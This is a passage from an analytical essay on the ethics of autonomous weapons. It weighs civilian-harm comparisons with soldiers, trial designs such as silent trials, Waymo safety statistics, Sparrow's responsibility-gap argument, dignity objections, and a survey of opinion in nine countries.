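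Jamming is a better reason to prefer autonomy. If the enemy cuts the radio link, the operator can't receive a warning or steer the drone, but software on board could still call off an attack. A soldier could choose a particular truck before launch, and the drone could turn away if it detected civilians nearby. The software could cancel the attack but not choose the target. This wouldn't work if the truck had moved out of sight, and then the army would have to choose between an autonomous search and no attack.

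Soldiers may also ignore the warnings, as senior commanders reportedly did before the strike on Minab, or trust software that is wrong. The record of soldiers with AI warnings therefore has to come from real crews with a normal workload. To continue the invented example, suppose the software notices 80% of the civilians whom average soldiers would otherwise kill, and the soldiers act on a share $h$ of these warnings. The number of deaths per 100 attacks is then

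$$12\,(1 - 0.8h)$$

If they act on three quarters of the warnings, about five civilians die. If they act on fewer than about 31%, more than nine die and the autonomous drone is safer. An army could raise $h$ by having the software lock the weapon until a second person has checked the warning. Commanders in a hurry might switch off the lock, but they could also lower an autonomous drone's certainty threshold.

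Lewis and Ilachinski see little sign that armies want such tools, and write that militaries bought even precision weapons to hit targets more effectively. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that autonomous weapons could follow the law better than people do, but worried about the lack of investment and interest in the controls this would require. If an army won't pay for software that warns its soldiers about civilians, it seems unlikely to pay to build the same care into a weapon that works alone.

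### How much error is tolerable

Even excellent software would leave some risk to civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski mention buildings missing from a database, a warehouse that has become a religious centre, and people who enter the area just before the order to attack. If perfection is impossible, somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Simpson and Müller use the engineering idea of tolerance to approach this question. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that were needed elsewhere. Regulators can't judge whether a drug is acceptable from one patient's hallucinations, and have to know how many patients had them. Similarly, one mistaken attack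 reveals little about whether a weapon is within its tolerance.

They set two conditions for autonomous weapons. Let $r_1$ be the risk that an all-human force wrongly kills a civilian on the other side, and $r_2$ the same risk when the force includes autonomous weapons. First,

$$r_2 < r_1$$

Second, $r_2$ must be as low as technologically feasible. A weapon that is slightly safer than soldiers still fails this requirement if its makers could reasonably have made it much safer.

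One objection is that the civilians never agreed to be exposed to these machines, while the soldiers who stay at home get most of the benefit. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies for an imaginary population of 20 million, where everyone faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy cuts expected deaths to 11 by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, which is unfair to them. Another removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths. Its benefits are unequal, but it makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think a safer autonomous weapon resembles the second policy, because the soldiers' risk disappears and the civilians' risk falls.

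That holds only if every group of civilians is safer. Suppose a weapon avoids most human errors but often mistakes farm tools for rifles. The average risk could fall while the risk to farmers rose, which would resemble the unfair policy. Testers would therefore have to publish separate error rates for groups such as farmers and ambulance crews.

The first condition also doesn't specify what equipment the all-human force has. Simpson and Müller believe that attackers owe civilians all reasonable precautions, so the force should presumably have warning software if it works and the army can afford it. A crew that uses this software while flying a drone remotely is out of danger, so an army can protect both its soldiers and civilians without autonomous weapons when the radio link works and there is time to think.

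Simpson and Müller don't claim that every weapon that meets both conditions is permissible, and they take seriously the worry that such weapons make war too likely. They want governments to test and license the weapons rather than ban them.

### Lewis's proposal and the self-driving car

In CNA's 2018 report, Lewis made the more practical proposal that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons mistakenly attack civilians or friendly forces. If autonomous weapons did so less often, he thought, using them might count as a "feasible precaution" under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. The article's rule on precautions also covers the choice of weapon. Trabucco and Heller go further and write that states with a safer autonomous weapon will be legally required to use it.

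But the duty covers all feasible precautions, so it isn't enough for the machine to be safer than unaided soldiers. If soldiers with warning software make the fewest mistakes, the same article supports using them. A duty to attack in the safest way also doesn't oblige anyone to carry out attacks that only the machine makes possible.

Lewis also warned against judging machines only by whether they follow the rules, using self-driving cars as an example. A 2015 University of Michigan study found that these cars were five times as likely to crash as conventional ones, although they were never at fault. In 2017, on its first day in service, a self-driving bus stopped correctly, but another vehicle backed into it. Lewis concluded that autonomous weapons would need something like defensive driving, such as checking again for civilians before firing even where the law doesn't strictly require it.

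Self-driving cars now have a far better record. By June 2026, taxis run by the American company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Compared with average human drivers in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. They don't measure improvement since 2015, because the older study compared crashes in general and covered earlier cars. But they show that a kind of machine can look worse than people in early tests and later become much safer than people, which is a reason not to base a permanent ban on early results.

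Waymo uses the average local driver as its main baseline to find out how its cars change the present situation. It has also tried stricter baselines. An insurance study covering 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models with better safety features. Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Armies would have similar trouble calculating a rate for alert, rested soldiers.

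Dombrovszki argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to self-driving cars. Waymo's results are evidence against the idea that software can never outperform people in a messy environment. But an enemy may well try to trick a weapon into attacking the wrong people, whereas other road users don't usually try to make a taxi hit a bystander. Waymo must also report its crashes to a regulator, and every injury it causes is a failure. Because a weapon is supposed to hit people or things, a tester has to find out who or what it hit before counting the attack as a success or a mistake.

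### Making the comparison fair

Even for cars, the comparison depends heavily on place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have 0.67 in San Francisco, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. The gap between an empty desert and a crowded town is presumably much wider for weapons.

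A fair military comparison has to give soldiers and the machine the same mission, because hunting isolated trucks is easier than helping troops under fire. The surroundings should have similar numbers of civilians and similar light and weather. The rules of engagement should also be the same. If soldiers may fire only when they are nearly certain, and the machine may fire at 80% certainty, the comparison measures the effect of the orders as well as the machine's performance.

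A study comparing the judgement of soldiers and software should give both the same video and intelligence. A buyer may instead want to compare them with the equipment each would really use. Researchers need to state which comparison they made, since a machine with worse judgement could still outperform soldiers if it had better cameras.

Enemy behaviour is the hardest thing to hold equal. Fighters who know that a machine looks for gun mounts will cover theirs or put dummy ones on civilian trucks. They may need several months to learn what works, so a good result in the first month may not last.

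### Who has to prove it

A state that wants to deploy an autonomous weapon controls the test data, and the weapon's mistakes kill people who had no say in deploying it. So it is reasonable to expect the state to show that the weapon is safer, rather than critics to show that it is more dangerous. If nobody knows whether $r_2$ is smaller than $r_1$, the state has not yet justified using the weapon under Simpson and Müller's conditions.

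Delay can also cause deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the introduction of self-driving cars. In the model, releasing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The same could be true of autonomous weapons, if they really were slightly safer and didn't lead to more attacks.

The smaller a machine's advantage, the harder it is to prove. If soldiers harm civilians in 1% of attacks, a machine must carry out about 300 attacks without harming any civilians before a tester can be 95% confident that its rate is lower, because $0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05. This assumes that the attacks are independent and typical of later use. Even after 271 million miles, Waymo doesn't have enough data to say whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

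### Silent trials

Testers can collect much of this evidence without letting the machine fire. In a silent trial, the machine receives the same video and intelligence as a human crew and records whether it would attack. The crew works as usual, without seeing the machine's answers. Both therefore face the same mission, surroundings and enemy. Investigators later try to find out who the people on the screen were.

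The machine should record more than a yes or no. Trabucco and Heller recommend dividing the task into steps. Their example is a civilian truck full of building supplies in an area where enemy forces are operating. An attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian and that it isn't carrying ammunition. Recording a separate answer for each step would show where the machine or the crew goes wrong. Conroy wants tests to include the factors that matter under the law of war, so a trial should also contain people who are surrendering or wounded.

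A silent trial can't reveal how the enemy would adapt, or whether commanders would order more attacks once they had the weapon. After a successful trial, an army could follow the gradual approach that Lewis recommends and begin with missions where civilians are rare, such as underwater combat.

The bigger difficulty is that investigators rarely learn whether people who weren't attacked were civilians. Suppose a crew and a machine both judge 1,000 vehicles. The crew attacks 60, the machine would have attacked 80, and 40 vehicles are on both lists. Investigators find that six of the crew's attacks hit civilians, and three of those six vehicles were also on the machine's list. But the crew didn't attack the other 40 vehicles on the machine's list, so nobody examined them. The machine would have made between three and 43 mistakes.

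Investigators could follow up a random sample of those 40 vehicles. If they traced 20 and found that four were civilian, they would estimate eight among the 40. The machine would then have made about 11 mistakes in 80 attacks, or 14%, compared with 10% for the crew. The sample has to be random because investigators would otherwise trace the easiest cases. A sample this small makes the estimate very uncertain, and tracing people behind enemy lines is slow and dangerous. It will often fail, because watching a man drive home and park his truck gives little evidence of whether he is a fighter.

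In a staged exercise, testers hire the actors and so know who everybody is, but actors may not behave like frightened villagers. Testers could also show the machine recordings of old incidents, such as the one in Kunar where soldiers mistook girls cutting grass for fighters. Investigators established the truth in that case because the soldiers had made a terrible mistake. A test of such cases would include hardly any of the soldiers' correct decisions, so almost any machine would look good compared with the soldiers. For a fair test, the army would also need recordings of people whom soldiers rightly left alone, and proof of who those people were.

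## Objections that do not depend on casualty numbers

Even if an army proved in trials that its autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than its soldiers do, some critics would still oppose using it. They reject Arkin's premise that people ought to prefer whatever harms fewer civilians. Some say that nobody could fairly take the blame for what the weapon does. Others say that it violates the dignity of the people it kills, or that killing is acceptable only when the killer acts for the right reasons.

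### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or misread the scene. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument has four premises:

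1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, because they neither controlled nor predicted what the machine chose.
3. The commander can't, because the machine chose its own target.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.

If all four are true, armies ought not to use such machines.

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for the deaths an army causes, because otherwise the army treats its enemies like vermin. He says relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

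Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home, and who are no longer responsible for what those children do. It is harder to decide whether the commander is responsible. If an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, the officer who ordered the shot is responsible, because the officer accepted that risk. But if a machine really makes its own choices, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too young to blame.

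In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, and if people would regret its suffering should it turn out to be innocent. He thinks such a machine would be a moral person. Its army would have to mourn it like a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines in soldiers' place.

This argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow writes that the weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia seems similar, since its operators sent it to a petrol station with software that looked for one kind of object. Those operators are easy to blame if they can be found. But Sparrow thinks a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. If software wrongly labels an aircraft as hostile and a pilot has seconds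 to act on the label, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame.

Müller replies that the demand for responsibility is too strict. Nobody may be responsible when a rare flood destroys a bridge, and he sees no reason to hold weapons to a stricter standard. He would rule out a weapon that often killed people with nobody responsible, but not one that did so rarely. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that the ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

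Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept blame in advance for whatever the machines do. This makes the blame less unfair, because the person agreed to it, and it might make a general think harder about where to send the machines. But accepting blame gives the general no more control over them, and the general still could not tell relatives why a machine killed their son.

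The best reply is probably that a commander can be guilty of taking a bad risk without having chosen the victim. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks one in 50 of the groups that try to surrender to it. A commander who launches it where many soldiers are likely to surrender is to blame for taking that risk. If nobody can estimate how often it will attack surrendering soldiers, launching it is reckless. Deaths would then have no culprit only where everybody took proper care and something unforeseeable happened, as with Müller's bridge. Sparrow could still object that the commander would be convicted of recklessness, while the human pilot would have faced a conviction for murder.

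### Dignity and respect

The best-known versions of the dignity argument come from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human life has a value that an attacker must take into account, even when the killing is lawful.
2. Only someone who understands what it means to take a life can do this.
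3. When an autonomous weapon picks a victim, nobody with that understanding considers the victim's life.
4. The weapon therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if a soldier would have fired too.

Heyns argued that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to data and leaves nobody who might show mercy. Asaro argues that a decision to kill requires human judgement, which people must not delegate to a machine. The objection applies even if the weapons comply with the law. According to Müller, Heyns accepted that they might do so in some circumstances, especially when used alongside soldiers.

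Sparrow later developed his own version in terms of respect, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people must treat each other as persons even while fighting. He noted that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who will die. If that officer can still respect the victims, perhaps an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can too, even though nobody decides that a particular enemy should die.

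Sparrow therefore turned to what killing with a robot expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows similar contempt, and he thinks states should ban the weapons for this reason.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls the dignity argument "an unusual, almost bizarre critique", as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He points out that armies have never recognised an enemy's right to a dignified death, which is hard to dispute given how horribly bombs and burning tanks kill people. But Heyns and Asaro are mainly concerned with how the attacker decides to kill, and the rules about corpses show that the law requires some respect for the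 enemy.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find killing by machines grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to the person killed whether a machine or a soldier did it. They also ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons differ from those to long-distance weapons that people guide.

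### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even a machine whose moral decisions were as good as a person's couldn't act for the right reasons. They assume that people who kill in war should do so for a good reason, such as stopping an attack, as well as choosing a lawful target. In their view, acting for a reason takes a mind that can recognise something as a reason. If machines have no such mind, it is wrong to let them decide whom to kill. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* explains this argument, then rejects it.

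Purves and his colleagues describe two soldiers. One is a racist who joins the army to kill people he hates but attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys the rules without caring about anybody. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, even if neither ever broke the law. Purves and his colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always have good reasons either. It argues that a machine that can't act for a bad reason is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for good reasons but may not. According to the paper, only ideal soldiers would be better in this respect, and even they might be the wrong choice if the machine saved more lives.

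The first part of this reply depends on how much worse it is to kill for a bad reason than for no reason. Suppose soldiers kill 100 enemies, 95 for good reasons and five out of hatred, while a machine kills the same 100 for no reason of its own. Judged by reasons alone, the machine does better only if killing out of hatred is more than 20 times as bad as killing for no reason. The argument about saving lives doesn't depend on any such assumption.

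*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and the responsibility gap, and holds that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. A weakness of the two arguments is that both require the machine to be enough of an agent to take the decision away from the commander, but not enough of one to have reasons or take the blame. If the machine is only a complicated tool, the commander made the decision, has reasons for it, and can take the blame.

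### Four hard cases

One way to test these arguments is to see whether they also condemn things that most people accept.

Sparrow thinks antipersonnel mines are wrong partly because they kill without anyone choosing the victim. Most states have joined the treaty that bans these mines, so it is hard to object that his view condemns too much. But a soldier who lays a mine on the path to a school is easy to blame, even though he didn't choose which child would step on it. If laying the mine is enough to make him responsible for the death, launching an autonomous weapon should be enough too.

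Oddly, the argument about reasons counts against a better mine but not a simple one. A simple mine makes no choices, so it can't be faulted for choosing without a reason, whereas a mine that recognised children and didn't explode would be making choices. Purves and his colleagues accept this result, but they add that the better mine's ability to spare civilians counts in its favour.

Suppose an officer orders artillery to fire a shell at a map reference where scouts have seen enemy infantry. The officer doesn't know which soldiers are there, or whether one of them is about to surrender. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, the shelling violates it, and so does most bombing. If considering what kind of people are there is enough, an officer can also do that before launching an autonomous weapon. The remaining difference is that the weapon selects among the people it finds,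 which hardly seems worse if it spares a medic whom the shell would have killed. Heyns and Asaro could reply that artillery often violates dignity too, but their objection would then apply to much of modern war.

Suppose a soldier hates the enemy but kills only lawful targets. There is no responsibility gap, and a human has made the decision, so the dignity argument seems to allow what he does. If its supporters also require the decision to be respectful, many killings by humans will not meet that requirement.

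According to the argument about reasons, a soldier who kills a lawful target because he enjoys killing acts wrongly, although his enjoyment alone doesn't make the killing a crime. This might seem too broad, since no army can keep out everyone like him. Purves and his colleagues answer this well by distinguishing failing to keep out a few such people from deciding to deploy large numbers of them. By the same reasoning, an army that taught its recruits to hate would also be acting wrongly, which seems right.

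Suppose a town of 1,000 civilians is about to be attacked. Soldiers would kill ten of them, and machines would kill five. A resident who could choose the attackers without knowing whether she would be killed would have a strong reason to choose the machines. If she did, anyone who rejected the machines to protect her dignity would be overruling her decision about her own life.

Sparrow discusses a real version of this choice, Brian Williams's argument that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were much more destructive. Sparrow answers that such consent is coerced, because people who probably did nothing to cause the war have to choose between two threats to their lives. He is right that their preference doesn't justify either attack, but it is good evidence about which attack wrongs them more.

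But the resident can't choose for her neighbours or for the enemy soldiers in the town. A neighbour might accept a higher risk so that a person would have to answer for his death, and these arguments are also meant to protect the soldiers' dignity.

### A prohibition or a wrong to weigh

Someone who accepts one of these arguments still has to decide whether it establishes a prohibition that no number of saved lives can override, or one wrong to weigh against others. Sparrow's argument about respect leads him to call for a ban. Purves and his colleagues say only that there is a strong reason against the weapons, and that a large enough benefit could outweigh this reason.

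Under an absolute prohibition, an army may not use machines that would kill five civilians even if its soldiers would kill 500, so the results of trials don't matter. Many people accept absolute prohibitions elsewhere, for example against torturing a prisoner's child to make the prisoner talk. But in war, most of the people harmed by the prohibition are civilians whom the machines would have spared. The prohibition leads to few additional civilian deaths if soldiers with good warning software do as well as the machines, and it may lead to none if the alternative is not to attack.

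Someone who weighs the wrong against lives needs to know how large the difference in harm is. Let $S$ be the number of civilians that soldiers would kill and $M$ the number that machines would kill in the same operations. Suppose that each killing by a machine involves an extra wrong as bad as $w$ deaths. The machines are then better only if

$$M(1+w) < S, \quad \text{or} \quad w < \frac{S}{M} - 1$$

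| Civilians killed by soldiers | Civilians killed by machines | Machines are better if $w$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 19 |

If machines kill 10% fewer civilians than soldiers do, even a small objection is enough to reject them, but if they kill 95% fewer, a critic who rejects them has to believe that being killed by a machine is at least 20 times as bad as being killed by a soldier.

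That calculation leaves out enemy soldiers. If both forces would also kill $E$ enemy soldiers, and killing them by machine involves the same extra wrong, the condition becomes

$$w < \frac{S-M}{M+E}$$

Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians, machines would kill five, and either force would kill 95 enemy soldiers. Let $w$ be the extra harm of being killed by a machine, as a fraction of the harm of a civilian's death. The machines halve civilian deaths, but they are better only if $w$ is below 0.05, because the extra harm applies to all 100 people they kill. Giving even fairly little weight to the dignity of enemy soldiers could therefore outweigh a large benefit to civilians.

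A critic might instead think that an army commits one wrong when it decides to hand killing over to machines, however many people the machines kill. If that wrong is as bad as 50 deaths, a weapon that saves ten civilians in a small campaign isn't worth using, but it could be worth using in a war where it saves 1,000.

None of the arguments determines how large $w$ should be, and people who accept the premises may disagree widely about it. The extra wrong from the responsibility gap presumably applies only to deaths for which nobody is to blame, which may be a small share of all deaths.

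### What people in nine countries think

Sparrow bases his argument about respect partly on what people take a killing by robot to express, so public opinion matters to it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report an online survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. It measured principled opposition by asking how far people agreed with three statements, none of which mentions accuracy or casualties: that machines should never take life-or-death decisions unless a person is in control, that autonomous weapons go against basic ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable.

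The survey also asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI. One was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Both columns of the table give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Principled opposition | Autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.08 | 4.98 |
| Finland | 5.57 | 4.22 |
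| France | 5.57 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 5.79 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 5.82 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.77 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.37 | 5.06 |
| United Kingdom | 5.70 | 3.89 |
| United States | 5.44 | 4.31 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. People with stronger principled opposition rated it lower, by about 0.17 points for each standard deviation of opposition. Belief in AI's benefits to society was more strongly associated with ratings, which were about 0.74 points higher for each standard deviation of that belief.

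If most people treated their opposition as an absolute prohibition, the ratings of the autonomous system would be close to 1, but they are not. Many people who agree that machines should "never" make such decisions therefore seem not to mean it quite literally. However, the system in the question was defensive, and the phrase "enemy units" may have made some people think of tanks. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon.

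The averages may also overstate acceptance, because people with strong principled opposition were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China.

The survey left out worries about results, such as civilian deaths or escalation, so it can't show whether these worries are more common than principled opposition. It also can't show how many people would change their minds if machines killed half as many civilians as humans do. Researchers could find out by asking people to choose between a human force that kills 100 civilians and a machine force that kills 90, then lowering the machine force's number until each person switches. The switching point would roughly estimate that person's $w$, and people who never switched would be treating the objection as a prohibition. Asking people in Ukraine, which the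 survey didn't cover, would be especially useful.

Even a perfect survey couldn't settle whether using the weapons is wrong. Agreement with the three statements supports Sparrow's claim that many people find killing by robot morally unacceptable. But if people got used to the weapons, his argument would imply that using them had become less disrespectful. Heyns and Asaro based dignity on the value of a human life rather than on convention, so on their view using the weapons would be just as wrong even if everyone stopped minding them.
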